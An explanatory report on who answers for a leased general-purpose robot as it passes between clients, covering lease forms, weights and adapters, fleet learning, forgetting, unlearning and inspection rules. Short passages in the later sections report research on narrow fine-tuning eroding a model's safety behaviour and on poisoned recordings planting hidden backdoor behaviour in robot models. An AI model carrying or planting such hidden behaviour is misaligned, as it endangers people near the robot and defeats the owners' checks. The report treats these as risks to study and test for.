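# Who answers for a leased general-purpose robot as it moves from client to client

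## The leased robot, the parties and what it means to answer for it

A leased general-purpose robot is a machine that one company owns and other businesses use in turn. The same humanoid might move crates in a warehouse one year, carry supplies around a hospital the next and greet visitors at a trade fair after that. While a business has the robot, its staff may change the settings or train the software further on their own tasks. If the robot later hurts someone, the cause may lie partly in what an earlier user did to it. Lawmakers have written very little for that situation, so lawyers have to rely on older rules about leases, injuries, defective products and workplaces, and on the businesses' contracts.

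### A robot without a fixed job

A conventional factory robot repeats a fixed program, in which an engineer has set the position, order and speed of each movement. If the arm moves too fast, a technician can find the speed setting in the program. Perlo, Robey and colleagues (2025), in *Embodied AI*, describe the newer machines as a cross between such robots, many of which lack autonomy and reasoning, and AI agents such as virtual assistants, many of which lack a body. They concede that "embodied AI", the usual name for the combination, is partly a marketing term.

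In newer robots, a foundation model does much of what the fixed program used to do. A foundation model is a large model that its developer trains on broad data and then adapts to many tasks. The version for robots, called a vision-language-action model, turns camera images and instructions into movements. Software converts the images and words into small coded pieces, the model predicts which pieces should come next, much as a chatbot does, and the robot converts the prediction into joint movements. What the model learns in training is stored in its weights, a very large set of numbers, none of which is a setting, such as a speed, that a technician could look up. Ordinary settings, such as a map of the building, are stored separately from the weights, and people can read and delete them.

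This is why an owner can lease one machine to unrelated clients. For a new job, the body stays the same and the machine gets a new instruction or, if that is not enough, fine-tuning, which is further training of the model on data from a particular task or site.

Working robots usually combine old and new methods. Agility, an American company, makes a humanoid called Digit that lifts plastic totes in warehouses. According to MoveTheNeedle.news' *Agility joins Nasdaq as Digit humanoid robots expand* (2026), Agility's engineers combine conventional control with demonstrations by remote operators, simulation and reinforcement learning, which refines behaviour through feedback on performance. The next version, Digit 5, will have interchangeable grippers and tools, so the owner will also be able to refit the hardware between jobs.

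"General-purpose" still describes an ambition better than current performance. For their CNN report *China's humanoid robots have captivated the world*, Liu and He visited a state-backed training centre in Beijing where more than 120 humanoids stood in rows while human trainers repeatedly guided each one through a single task. The tasks ranged from sorting packages to changing diapers. UBTECH, a large Chinese maker, told them that its best models reach about 80% of human productivity, and only on certain tasks such as stacking boxes. One rental entrepreneur called today's humanoids "basically oversized toys". Perlo and colleagues warn of accidents where the place of use does not closely match the training data. They mainly mean the move from simulation to the real world, but a move from a warehouse to a hospital plausibly carries the same risk.

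Chinese officials are nevertheless planning for that kind of spread. *Training Initiative for Humanoid Robots, Embodied Intelligence* (Tang, 2026) summarises a national programme that covers humanoid and four-legged robots for fields including warehousing, retail, medical care and disaster relief. Beijing Municipal Government's planning form, *人形机器人与具身智能实景实训工作计划表（模板）*, has a checkbox for a deployment that has carried over into another industry.

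### The parties

The same form has separate entries for the user, the maker or service provider, and the supplier of the model, which match three of the parties in a lease of this kind. The model developer trains the foundation model. The maker builds the robot and sells or leases it under its own name. The client, or lessee, uses the robot at its own site for the term of the lease. The owner, or lessor, comes between the maker and the client, and leases the robot out and takes it back.

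One company can fill several of these roles. Agility builds Digit, trains its skills and keeps ownership of the robots it rents out. Autobot Rentals, a Norwegian company, instead buys service robots from Chinese makers, rents them to hotels and handles installation and maintenance, according to Liu Qiyu's *Renting robots, by the month* (China Economic Net, 2026).

Earlier clients are the parties an ordinary accident inquiry is most likely to miss. They have no contract with the present client and may not know where the robot went. Yet their fine-tuning, settings or data may remain in the machine as training residue unless the owner resets it, which means returning its software, weights, settings and stored data to a recorded earlier state. The operator is the person who runs the robot on the day. In China, operators need no licence. *机器人表演伤人，谁该为安全兜底？* (胡, 2026) reports a former rental worker's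 claim that a quick learner can master the common models in an hour or two. The injured person may be an employee of the client, a patient or a passer-by, and has usually signed nothing. Any of the businesses may have an insurer.

An accident in the Chinese city of Xiangyang shows how many parties might have to answer for a robot, even in a single demonstration. In November 2025, staff at a science museum were showing a robot to a kindergarten group and misjudged the safe distance. The robot kicked a five-year-old girl in the upper lip. A lawyer whom 胡 consulted considered the liability of the museum as manager of a public place, the company that ran the exhibits, the worker at the controls and the robot's brand, which in the lawyer's view would owe nothing without evidence of a defect. The family and the museum took more than nine months to settle. Nobody in that account asks who had the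 robot before. The question may have been unnecessary for a machine that repeats a stock routine, but it would be an obvious one if a previous client had retrained the robot.

### Forms of hire

In an operated hire, the owner supplies both the robot and the person who runs it. This is the normal arrangement for events in China. Manila Bulletin's *short term rental boom puts humanoid robots to work on short gigs* (2026) reports that one engineer per robot is typical. Liu and He found humanoids offered from 3,500 yuan ($517) a day, including shipping and an operator. Zhang Li, a law professor, told the newspaper Legal Daily that the owner in such a deal is more than a lessor because it provides equipment, operation and technical service together.

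In a bare hire, the client rents only the robot and has its own people run it, so the owner sees little of what happens during the term. Legal Daily's *机器人租赁纠纷频发，责任如何认定* describes a lessor in Hunan province who rented out a humanoid on these terms in October 2025 and got it back with a sticking arm joint. He kept part of the deposit to pay for the repair. The client said the joint had stuck before delivery, and sued. The lessor refunded the money because his records were too sparse to prove the robot's condition at handover. With the same records, a change in the robot's model weights would have been much harder to argue about than a stiff joint, which both sides could see and test.

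In a finance lease, the lessor only funds equipment that the client chose from a supplier, and may never handle the robot. Liu Qiyu reports that the Beijing Economic-Technological Development Area subsidises finance leases of robots at 10% of the rental cost, up to 3 million yuan per company a year. In an operating lease, the owner expects the machine back with useful life left and then leases it again, so this is the form that produces a chain of clients.

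Subscription, or "robot as a service", is mainly a way of charging. The client pays a regular fee that covers the robot, servicing, software upgrades and remote support, according to Open Magazine's *Renting Robots Is the Future*. Agility charges about $8,500 a month plus a $25,000 deployment fee, or roughly $535,000 over five years, according to the company's securities filing, as reported by Crowe (2026) in *Agility Robotics reports $1.8M revenue ahead of humanoid SPAC*. A client that buys the robot for about $200,000 and pays separately for deployment, software and maintenance would spend about $400,000 over the same period.

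The word "subscription" doesn't show who controls the robot from day to day. The client's staff may give the robot its tasks while the provider monitors and manages it remotely. NERIC's *An Introduction to Robotics as a Service* treats this remote role as a normal part of the model. A subscription can therefore resemble a bare hire in how the client's staff use the robot on the warehouse floor, and an operated hire in how the provider manages it through software.

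### How large the market is

China has by far the most visible rental trade. Legal Daily, citing the company database Qichacha, reported 153,000 firms with some connection to robot rental as of 2 April 2026, and 38,200 registrations during 2025, up 55.7% from 2024. The research firm iiMedia, cited by 胡, estimated the market at about 1 billion yuan (roughly $148 million) in 2025 and expected it to pass 10 billion yuan in 2026.

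Neither figure deserves much weight. If 153,000 firms had shared 1 billion yuan, each would have averaged about 6,500 yuan for the year, or around two days' rent for a basic humanoid, so most of them can hardly be running a fleet. In December 2025, Shanghai Municipal Government's *Shanghai launches nation's first open robot leasing platform* (2025) had already attributed the two numbers behind the tenfold rise to an executive of AgiBot, a leading maker that co-founded the platform. Securities Times also reported that daily rents fell from about 30,000 yuan in the early days to around 3,000, so revenue can grow tenfold only if hire days grow even faster. Most of the work is entertainment, such as shop openings, shows and guided tours.

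The government wants to move the trade beyond that. In June 2026 the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology and the commission that supervises state-owned companies issued a joint notice on training humanoids in real workplaces. They encouraged "humanoid robot as a service", with pay-per-use and operating leases, to lower the entry cost for clients. Xinhua's *实景实训行动启动 人形机器人加速开启“作业模式* (2026) reports that they also called for better identity records for each machine and for work on humanoid insurance. By the end of 2026, they aim to have more than 100 high-value uses and the capacity to deploy on the order of 10,000 robots.

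American deployments are fewer and closer to ordinary industrial work. Agility reports more than 65,000 operating hours across nine customer sites, according to Crowe, and had net sales of $1.8 million in 2025. Robots are probably working at fewer than nine sites, since Nexithon Technologies' *The Humanoid Deployment Ledger* (2026) describes the nine as committed facilities. It puts the number of robots at each customer in single digits. The logistics company GXO has used Digit under a subscription since 2024 and plans to add two more warehouses in early 2027. GXO has also agreed with another maker, Apptronik, to roll out up to 1,000 humanoids as a service over four years, subject to successful trials, according to Robotics & Automation News' *GXO and Apptronik plan rollout of up to 1,000 humanoid robots* (2026). Agility's largest order, worth more than $300 million, is for 1,000 robots on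 a three-year contract that GeekWire describes as dependent on milestones.

Older robots built for narrower tasks still make up larger rental fleets in the United States. Open Magazine counts about 100 Moxi delivery robots rented out in American hospitals and more than 250 industrial robots in the fleet of Formic, a Chicago company. Rentals were a tiny but growing share of the overall robot market in August 2025, according to industry figures in The Star's *Rented robots get the worst jobs and help factories keep the humans* (2025). In Europe, Autobot's hotel robots are a comparable but much simpler case.

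The parts of the problem already exist, but mostly in separate deployments. Chinese event robots change hands from day to day and perform near crowds, but they repeat set routines. Digit does industrial work with trained skills, but MoveTheNeedle.news notes that Agility's humanoids have so far operated in safeguarded cells away from employees. Agility is designing Digit 5 to work closer to people. Some lessors also have a reason to move robots between clients often. Futuring Robot, a Shanghai maker that charges households 3,000 yuan a month, told China Economic Net that it wants its machines in more homes to discover new needs and test their reliability. Its co-founder added that some cheap household rentals exist mainly to collect training data.

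### Four senses of "answer for"

People who ask who answers for a robot may be asking about any of four things:

- preventing the harm, which is the task of whoever could have checked, changed or stopped the robot beforehand;
- compensating the injured person, through a settlement or after a court judgment;
- facing a regulator, who may be able to order changes, halt the robot's use or impose a fine even if the injured person never sues;
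- bearing the final cost, meaning the loss that stays with each business after insurance, indemnities (contract promises to cover another party's losses from claims by others) and recourse (the right of a party that has paid the injured person to recover from others who were responsible).

The answers can be different parties for a single accident. In March 2026, four humanoids were performing in a shopping centre in Linyi, Shandong. Staff had put up a cordon and warned people to stay back, but a boy crossed it and a robot's leg struck him during a martial arts routine. The rental company paid all his medical costs. A company representative told Legal Daily that the robot could not stop the routine promptly once it had received the command. If that is right, whoever designed the stop function may have been better placed to prevent the injury than the company that paid for it. The company's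 contracts generally covered the fee and the length of the show but included very little about accidents. In the representative's experience, rental firms often accept the whole cost to keep a client's goodwill.

Regulators often play no part in robot injury cases. After a road accident in China, the police issue a document that divides responsibility among the drivers. The lawyer whom 胡 consulted said that robot injuries usually have no such trusted third party, so the injured person has to go to court. Beijing has begun a pilot scheme under which officials approve commercial robot shows in advance and require a safety officer and an electronic fence.

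### The warehouse and the hospital

The rest of this report uses one hypothetical example. An owner leases a humanoid robot to warehouse A, which trains it to pass crates quickly. When the lease ends, A returns the robot, and the owner clears A's settings but keeps the improved weights.

The owner then leases the same robot to hospital B for $3,000 a month. After twelve months, when the hospital has paid $36,000 in rent, the robot swings a crate at warehouse speed and injures a visitor. The visitor's loss is $200,000.

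## What each client can change in a robot, and what stays after its return

In the warehouse and hospital example, the robot still moved at warehouse speed because the owner had cleared its settings but not its weights. Settings and weights are only two of the places where a robot stores what its users teach it, and in some systems the weights are on a server that the owner doesn't run.

### The layers, from the motors up

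Motor controllers, the lowest layer of the robot's software, turn a target position for each joint into electric current many times a second. Certified safety functions, such as the emergency stop, usually run on separate hardware so that a fault in the rest of the software cannot disable them. The vision-language-action model works above both and chooses the movements.

Recent systems add another model for planning. *Gemini Robotics 2 brings whole body intelligence to robots* (Parada, 2026) describes three models that Google DeepMind announced in July 2026. A planning model talks to people and organises tasks that last several minutes, a vision-language-action model turns each step into movement, and a smaller movement model can run on the robot without a network connection. According to Google's *Introducing Gemini Robotics ER 2*, the planning model can pass the movements to any vision-language-action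 model and can call user-defined functions. A client could therefore change what the robot does by connecting a new function, without altering any weights.

Makers differ in how much of this they open to clients. A typical arrangement looks like this:

| Layer | Who normally changes it | After a restart | How to undo a change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Motor control and certified safety functions | The maker or a technician it authorises | Stays | Reload the approved configuration and test it again |
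| Vision-language-action model | The model developer, through updates | Stays | Reinstall the earlier version |
| Fine-tuned weights | Whoever has access to training: client, owner or maker | Stay | Remove the adapter, or reload weights from before the training |
| Task instructions | The client's staff | Single commands end with the task; saved ones stay | Delete the saved ones |
| Speed and force limits | The client's supervisor, up to the maker's maximum | Usually stay | Restore the recorded values |
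| Site maps | The client's staff or the installer | Stay | Delete them and map the new site |
| Stored memory and logs | The software writes them during use | Working memory goes; the rest stays | Erase them, including copies on servers |

Restarting the robot therefore undoes almost nothing.

A speed limit in the controller applies to any movement the model outputs. An instruction to "move slowly" is only one of the model's inputs, and the model may follow it badly. If hospital B had set a low limit in the controller, the crate would have moved slowly whatever the warehouse had taught the robot. Clearing the warehouse's settings may have raised the limit, if the warehouse had set it below the factory maximum.

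Some safety behaviour now depends on the learned layers. Parada reports that Google DeepMind's planning model can detect people nearby and call a safety function to stop the robot if someone comes too close. The stop itself may be conventional, but a learned model determines when it is triggered. Google DeepMind has also built a test, ASIMOV-Agentic, to measure whether the planning model refuses unsafe calls and requests human help when it is uncertain. Further training could plausibly change the model's behaviour in these situations, but not an emergency stop that runs on separate hardware.

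Task instructions can become permanent if engineers train a model on them. Physical Intelligence, an American developer of robot models, coached its π0.7 model through cooking a sweet potato in an air fryer, one spoken step at a time. After several rounds of coaching, engineers can use the instructions to fine-tune a planning model, which then produces the steps without a coach. Deleting the saved instructions would not remove what the planning model had learned from them.

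Memory can also carry behaviour from one job to the next. In March 2026, Physical Intelligence gave its models long-term and short-term memory for tasks longer than ten minutes. *Zetta ζ* (2026) describes a simulated system that stores small routines for noticing a recurring failure, such as an unstable grip, and recovering from it. Its performance improved as it collected routines, although the model's weights stayed frozen. Some routines also helped with tasks other than those they came from. An owner who restored only the weights of such a robot would leave every routine in place.

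Maps and logs are less likely to cause an injury, but they can reveal a former client's private information. Perlo and colleagues cite research in which commercial robots disclosed proprietary information in response to simple prompts. A robot that still holds the floor plan and camera recordings from a hospital could disclose them at its next site.

### How fine-tuning changes the weights

Suppose that warehouse A wants the robot to pass crates quickly. The usual method, imitation learning, works as follows:

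1. A worker guides the robot through the task by remote control, perhaps 100 times. The software records the camera images, the instruction and the position of every joint, often 30 times a second.
2. An engineer chooses the weights to start from and decides which of them the training may change.
3. The training program gives the model a recorded image and instruction, and the model predicts the next movements. The program then measures how far the prediction is from what the worker did. This distance is the loss, L.
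4. The program calculates how each weight affects the loss and shifts the weight slightly in the direction that reduces it. In symbols, W_new = W_old − η∇L, where ∇L is the slope of the loss and η is a small step size. The program repeats this thousands of times.
5. The engineer tries several versions on the robot and keeps the best one for daily work.

The model learns how fast to move from the worker's recordings, without anyone typing in a speed. If the worker swung the crates fast, the recorded joint positions are far apart from one moment to the next, and the model learns to produce positions that are equally far apart. If nobody walked past during the recording, the model has no examples of slowing down for a passer-by. Deleting the recordings after training does not change the model's weights.

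Fine-tuning needs little data. Google DeepMind (2025) said its first model to run on the robot itself could learn a new task from 50 to 100 demonstrations. Its 2026 successor can adapt to a new robot body with fewer than 200 examples and a few hours of training, according to Google DeepMind's *Gemini Robotics On-Device 2*. A newer model, from November 2026, is meant to learn even faster, according to InfoQ's *DeepMind's Gemini Robotics 2.5 Aims to Make Robots Safer, More Dexterous* (2026). Physical Intelligence has a method that improves a robot's performance on precise tasks using a few hours of data from its own attempts.

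These figures, which come from the developers, show how quickly a client could change a robot, but not how reliably it works after so little training. At two minutes per demonstration, 100 demonstrations take three hours and twenty minutes, so warehouse A could record everything it needed in one shift. A robot on monthly leases could go through a dozen rounds of training in a year.

Most clients cannot yet train a robot on their own. Google DeepMind offers its on-robot model only to trusted testers, and Physical Intelligence has a waiting list. For now, the maker or the model developer will probably do much of the training for clients.

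The training may also happen far from the robot. Physical Intelligence's *Frontier Models for Every Robot* (2026) describes a service in which customers upload their data, fine-tune a model on the company's computers and run it over the network. If an owner wiped the robot's disk, the fine-tuned model would still be on the server, and reconnecting the robot to it would bring back the earlier client's training.

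Physical Intelligence can also update the underlying models rapidly. One of its partners, which makes robots for packing online orders, told the company that performance at customers' sites had improved considerably with each generation from π0 to π0.6. A robot's behaviour can therefore change during a lease even when nobody on site has trained it.

### Adapters and merged weights

Engineers often avoid changing the original weights at all. They freeze them and train a small addition, called an adapter. In the most common version, low-rank adaptation or LoRA, each large table of weights becomes

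W = W₀ + BA

where W₀ is the original table and B and A are two much smaller ones. (The letters are the standard names and have nothing to do with warehouse A and hospital B.) If W₀ has 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, it contains about 16.8 million numbers. With B at 4,096 by 16 and A at 16 by 4,096, the adapter has 131,072 numbers, less than 1% as many.

If the software keeps the adapter in a separate file, the owner can easily undo the training by removing BA, which leaves W₀ as it was. The owner could also store the warehouse's adapter and load it again when the next warehouse wants the robot.

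Engineers sometimes add BA to W₀ once instead and save only the sum, because a merged model is simpler to run. Nobody can recover W₀ from the sum alone, since many different pairs of matrices add up to the same result. To restore W₀, the owner needs either a copy of it or the adapter, which it can subtract with a small rounding error. If the owner recorded the version, W₀ is easy to find for a public model such as the original π0, whose weights Physical Intelligence released in February 2025. For a private model, the owner depends on the maker's archive.

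Successive clients make the bookkeeping harder. Suppose the owner merges the warehouse's training into the base, and the hospital then trains an adapter of its own:

W = W₀ + Δ_warehouse + Δ_hospital

Each Δ is the change from one client's training. When the hospital returns the robot, the owner removes Δ_hospital, which restores a recorded earlier state that still includes the warehouse's training. The owner could instead remove Δ_warehouse and keep Δ_hospital, but the hospital's adapter learned its corrections on top of the warehouse's changes, so the result would be a combination that nobody had trained or tested.

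### Fleet learning

In fleet learning, a developer trains one shared model on data from many robots, then sends the new model to every robot. Physical Intelligence's *π∗0.6* (2025) describes a suitable method. Robots attempt a task on their own, and people step in to correct them. The developer uses both the attempts and the corrections to train an estimate of how much each action helped, then trains the model to favour the more helpful actions. AgiBot has disclosed a training system that spreads such trial-and-error learning over about a hundred robots, according to 董 in *机器人“ChatGPT时刻”最快两年！*. Both are developers' training programmes, but the owner of a rental fleet could apply the same methods to its clients' data.

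A single training step shows why one client's share is then so hard to take out. If the warehouse, the hospital and other sites all contribute, the step is roughly

W_next = W_now − η × (average of g_warehouse, g_hospital, …)

where each g is the change that one site's data calls for. At the next step, the program calculates every g afresh, starting from weights that the warehouse's data has already shifted. The hospital's later contributions would have been different without the warehouse. Subtracting all the warehouse's contributions at the end therefore doesn't give the model that would have existed without them. For that, the developer has to go back to weights from before the warehouse joined and train again on everyone else's data.

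Meanwhile, the shared model has spread the warehouse's influence to robots that were never there. An owner who wipes a returned robot and then installs the latest fleet model restores that influence. The client's contract normally determines whether its data may go into a shared model. A later section on leases covers these terms.

### Whether new training erases the old

If hospital B trains the robot on its own tasks, the new training might overwrite what the robot learned at the warehouse, which researchers call catastrophic forgetting. This unintended loss would be convenient for the owner, but experimental results differ on how often it happens.

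The best evidence from physical robots comes from Zhu, Hong and colleagues (2026), in *Can Vision-Language-Action Models Learn from Real-World Data Continually without Forgetting?*. They recorded 300 to 500 demonstrations of each of ten tasks, such as stacking, hanging and folding clothes. Five tasks used one robot arm and five used two. They then fine-tuned Physical Intelligence's π0.5 model on the one-armed tasks, one after another. Afterwards it averaged 31.4 out of 100 on those tasks, while models trained on a single task averaged 86.9. It scored 20 and 0 on the first two tasks and 85 on the last. The two-armed tasks gave a similar result, 38.3 against 88.0.

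Forgetting almost disappeared when the researchers mixed old recordings into each new round of training, a technique called experience replay. The average rose to 97.2 for both sets of tasks. Keeping old recordings equal to 2% of the data was enough to prevent any loss on average.

*Pretrained Vision-Language-Action Models are Surprisingly Resistant to Forgetting in Continual Learning* (2026) reports that, in simulation, two robot models forgot very little with replay. Without it, their success on earlier tasks fell by an average of 56 to 76 percentage points. By contrast, *Simple Recipe Works* (2026), also in simulation, found little or no forgetting without replay in models that learned one task after another. Those models used adapters and reinforcement learning, so they learned by practising each new task rather than by copying demonstrations.

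The training method may explain much of the difference, and so may the use of simulation. Zhu and colleagues argue that simulation makes forgetting look rarer than it is, because simulated tasks resemble one another too closely and the models may have seen similar material in their original training.

A hospital would rarely have the warehouse's recordings, so it would normally train the robot without replaying them. Training on demonstrations would probably damage the crate-passing skill, while trial and error might leave it intact. A model developer that keeps every client's recordings and replays them would preserve the skill on purpose.

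A robot may retain traces of a skill it seems to have lost. *Pretrained Vision-Language-Action Models are Surprisingly Resistant to Forgetting in Continual Learning* tested this in simulation. After a model had been trained on a new task, the researchers took the part that handles images and language and trained it on the old task again. It regained its best earlier performance in 6 to 11% of the original training steps, while a smaller model without broad earlier training needed between 33% and 187%. The researchers supplied all the original data for the old task, so this doesn't show that old habits return by themselves. But an owner who sees the robot fail at crates cannot conclude that the warehouse's training is gone from its weights.

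None of these experiments followed a robot from one real client to another. The nearest equivalent is the sequence of ten tasks in Zhu and colleagues' laboratory, where one team recorded all the demonstrations on the same equipment. Real clients would have different buildings, staff and habits, and some would keep no record of what they had trained the robot to do.

### Whether narrow training weakens safety behaviour

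Forgetting can also remove something the next client needs. If the maker had taught the robot by demonstration to slow down near people, the warehouse's training might have unintentionally weakened that habit. Zhu and colleagues measured task success, not caution, so this is an inference from their results.

The more direct evidence comes from a model that reads images and text but doesn't control a robot. *Narrow Fine-Tuning Erodes Safety Alignment in Vision-Language Agents* (2026) reports that Gemma3-4B, a small Google model, began to behave badly on unrelated tasks too after it was fine-tuned on harmful material from a narrow field. Larger adapters made the effect stronger. With one adapter size, the measured rate of bad behaviour was about 71 when the test included images and about 41 with text alone, so a text-only safety check would have missed much of the problem. Training data in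 which only 10% of the material was harmful still did substantial damage. Further training on harmless material reduced the bad behaviour considerably but did not eliminate it.

We can't apply these figures to the warehouse, because recordings of fast crate handling are not harmful material in the sense of that experiment, and a robot's caution around people may not depend on the same parts of a model as a chatbot's refusals. Whether narrow, well-meant training makes a robot less careful is an open question. Somebody could test it fairly cheaply by measuring how close a robot lets people get before and after it learns an ordinary warehouse task.

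Deliberate tampering is a separate risk. A few poisoned recordings can plant hidden behaviour in a robot model without affecting its normal work, according to *Vision-Language-Action Safety* (2026), and that behaviour can survive later training.

### Removing what a client taught

An owner that has lost W₀, or wants to keep part of the warehouse's training, could try to remove only the unwanted part. Researchers call this unlearning. The most informative test used a real robot arm. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Demonstration Unlearning in Imitation Learning for Robotics*, recorded 130 demonstrations of moving a cup to a target. In 30 of them, the person released the cup in the wrong place, which knocked the target object over. The researchers trained two models on all 130. One was π0.5 with an adapter, and the other was ACT, a model that they trained from scratch. They then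 tried several ways to get rid of the influence of the 30 bad demonstrations, and gave each version 20 trials:

| What the researchers did | π0.5, successes out of 20 | ACT, successes out of 20 |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing further | 2 | 5 |
| Trained again without the 30 bad demonstrations | 19 | 20 |
| Continued training on the 100 good ones | 18 | 9 |
| Edited the bad movements towards good ones | 17 | 18 |
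| Trained the model to do badly on the 30 | 8 | 7 |

Less than a quarter of the demonstrations had been bad, but they were enough to ruin performance on the task. For π0.5, retraining meant fitting a new adapter to the same frozen base, so the result also shows on hardware why an owner should keep W₀. Continued training on good data worked almost as well as retraining for π0.5 but much worse for ACT, so an owner cannot assume that the next client's ordinary training will undo the effects of the last client's.

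The repaired models still differed from models that had never seen the bad data. Li and colleagues tested whether an auditor could tell from the size of a model's errors which recordings it had trained on. A score of 1 means the auditor always ranks the training recordings correctly, and 0.5 is chance. The retrained versions of π0.5 scored about 0.56. All the edited versions and the one with continued training scored 1.0, the same as the unrepaired model.

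How the robot moves matters more to the injured visitor than a detectable trace does, and some of the movement had survived too. The retrained model gripped the cup at nearly the same angle every time, with a spread of 0.8 degrees, compared with about 6 to 9 degrees in the other versions. The repairs had corrected where the robot let go of the cup but not its irregular grip, which the success count didn't show.

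The faulty habit also depended on where the cup started. The unrepaired π0.5 succeeded from two of the 20 starting positions, and the fault did not appear in those trials. A technician who tested only those two positions would have passed the robot. The experiment covered only one task, and the researchers tested the versions one after another, so conditions may have changed between them. With 20 trials each, the difference between 17 and 19 successes means little.

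Other evidence suggests that unlearning can easily do harm. In a simulation by the same team, 13 of 14 unlearning methods cut the robot's success by at least two-thirds. Ranjan and Polyzou (2026), in *VLA-Forget*, found a similar trade-off with OpenVLA, a public robot model, using recorded robot data and a simulated pushing task. The crudest method, which trains the model to do badly on the unwanted behaviour, scored 93 for forgetting on the recorded data but only 40 for success at other tasks. Their own method had the same forgetting score and kept success at 78. It edits the parts of the model that process images, connect images to words and choose actions, because an unwanted habit can be spread across all of them.

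Ranjan and Polyzou say their method is approximate and does not certify erasure. They also tested it after quantisation, which compresses a model to fit on a smaller computer by storing each weight less precisely. Quantisation can bring back forgotten behaviour. Their method reduced this recovery by 55% compared with the alternatives but did not eliminate it. An owner that tests only the full model before compressing it has not tested the version that runs on the robot.

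Some developers correct the model while it runs, without changing its weights. *Sparse Feature Policy Unlearning Mitigates State Hallucination in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) instead writes the correction into the weights, so it persists without repeated intervention. If the correction is a separate program, an owner who resets a leased robot's software at handover but keeps the weights could delete the correction and bring back the fault.

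### When a reset is exact

A reset is exact when every file that affects the robot's behaviour is identical to the recorded copy. A technician can check this with a cryptographic hash, a short fingerprint that changes if even one number in a file changes. Reloading saved weights or removing a separate adapter from an untouched base can pass this check. Continued training, unlearning and subtracting an adapter from merged weights cannot, because they produce new weights that are at best similar to the old ones.

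Unlike all of these, retraining without a client's data completely removes the influence of that data, provided that the starting weights contain none of it. However, retraining produces a new model, which needs its own tests.

The recorded copy has to include more than the weights. Zhu and colleagues found that their results depended heavily on how the software scales the model's output into joint movements. Robot software commonly keeps those scaling numbers in a small file beside the weights. If an owner restored the old weights but left the newer scaling file in place, the robot might reach further or move faster than it ever had. The copy should also cover the planning model, any functions a client has connected, the controller's limits, saved instructions and stored memory. If the model runs on a server, the owner needs the developer to confirm which version the robot will use.

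The date of the copy matters too. In the example, removing the fast crate handling would require a copy from before the warehouse's training, because a copy from the end of the warehouse's lease would fully restore it.

The owner has a commercial reason not to go back that far. The warehouse's training made the robot better at moving crates, and the next client might pay for that. If the training had been stored in a separate adapter, the owner could have switched it off for the hospital and kept it for other warehouses. If it had been merged into the weights and no earlier copy existed, the owner could have retrained the robot to move more slowly, which would have fixed the habit inexactly, or set a low speed limit in the controller, which would have contained the habit without removing it. Clearing the settings neither fixed nor contained it. A later section considers whether such training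 also legally makes a client or an owner a manufacturer.

Even an exact reset restores only the software. After a year of handling crates, a joint may be looser and a camera may have shifted on its mount, so the same files can produce different movements. Perlo and colleagues note that continuous learning already causes problems for safety tests designed for machines that stay the same. The owner of a returned robot therefore has to check both its files and its physical condition. Companies that rent out older kinds of equipment have long experience with physical inspections.

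## How rental fleets inspect equipment between customers

In the Hunan deposit dispute, the owner, whom Legal Daily identifies only as Mr Zeng, could not prove that the humanoid's arm joint had begun to stick during the client's bare hire. In the lawsuit, the client also challenged how Zeng had assessed the damage. Zeng voluntarily refunded the deposit, partly because proving his case would have taken time and effort.

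Chinese robot lessors have no common standard for telling damage from ordinary wear, and few independent assessors to consult. Most set their own rules. Liu Xiaocheng, who rents out a little over 20 machines in Shandong, charges clients for obvious damage but not for light scratches. Deposits are usually a few thousand yuan, but for some high-end models they roughly equal the price of the robot, so a lot of money can depend on the lessor's rules.

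Companies that rent out cranes, lifts, cars and aircraft have much more developed rules. The American rules for cranes on construction sites are in *29 Cfr 1926.1412 -1926.14014* (2024), from eCFR, the government's online edition of federal regulations. Britain has *The Lifting Operations and Lifting Equipment Regulations 1998* (LOLER). The trade magazine Lift and Access summarises the American industry standards for aerial lifts, which raise workers on a platform. The U.S. Code contains a 2015 ban on renting out recalled cars, and eCFR's *Maintenance records* lists the records that aircraft owners and operators must keep.

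| Equipment | What triggers a check | Who makes it | Record | If someone skips it or finds a fault |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Construction cranes, US | Each shift, month and year; a modification, repair or possible overload; three idle months | A "competent person" each shift; a "qualified person" yearly and after changes | Monthly results for 3 months, yearly results for 12 | Nobody may use an unsafe crane; the workplace safety agency can fine the employer |
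| Lifting equipment, Britain | Every 6 months if it lifts people, otherwise usually 12; some new sites; exceptional circumstances | A competent person | A written report to the employer and any lessor | Nobody may use it until the fault is fixed; a breach is a crime |
| Aerial lifts, US | Each sale, lease or rental; each day or shift; three months or 150 hours; each year | A mechanic qualified on that type; the operator for daily checks | The maker's checklist | The lift stays out of service; the standard has no fines of its own |
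| Rental cars, US | A recall notice | The rental company, which searches its fleet | The notice, with vehicle numbers | No rental until the repair; the road safety agency can punish the company |
| Aircraft, US | Flying hours, calendar dates, maintenance and alterations | A certificate holder, who signs the aircraft back into service | A continuous history, which goes to the next buyer | The aviation regulator can ground the aircraft or fine the operator |

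Nobody wrote these rules for robots, so what follows about robots is mostly inference.

### When an inspection is due

Regular scheduled inspections suit ropes, brakes and joints because these parts wear out. Stored model weights don't degrade with age, but an afternoon of training can change them, so it is more useful to inspect them after events such as training than on a fixed schedule.

American crane rules have the closest equivalent to an inspection after fine-tuning. After any modification that affects safe operation, including one to a "critical part of a control system", a qualified person must inspect the crane and test how it works before anyone uses it. If a robot's owner followed the same rule, each round of fine-tuning would require an inspection, because the weights control most of what the robot does. After a repair, the inspector must also test other components that the repair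 may have affected. Similar tests would be sensible after fine-tuning, since training a robot on one task can change how it performs others.

Another crane rule requires the employer to stop work if a load may have exceeded the crane's capacity, until a qualified person has inspected the structure. The equivalent event for a humanoid is a fall. In May 2026, according to Legal Daily, an operator preparing for a school show in Wuhan touched the wrong control, and the robot lost its balance while getting up, fell and damaged a camera. A knocked camera can change how a robot moves even if all its files stay the same.

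Under LOLER, no business may hand over lifting equipment, or use equipment from another business, without physical evidence of the last examination the regulations required. But that examination may be old. A robot examined in January and trained by the warehouse in February could go to the hospital in November with valid papers. The training would require a new examination only if it counted as one of the "exceptional circumstances" that endanger safety.

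LOLER might apply directly to some robots. It defines lifting equipment as work equipment for lifting or lowering loads, which could plausibly include a humanoid that moves crates. Its duties extend to anyone in business who controls the equipment, to the extent of their control. The exemption for suppliers covers sales and hire-purchase but not ordinary leases, so a lessor that kept some control over the robot would share the duties.

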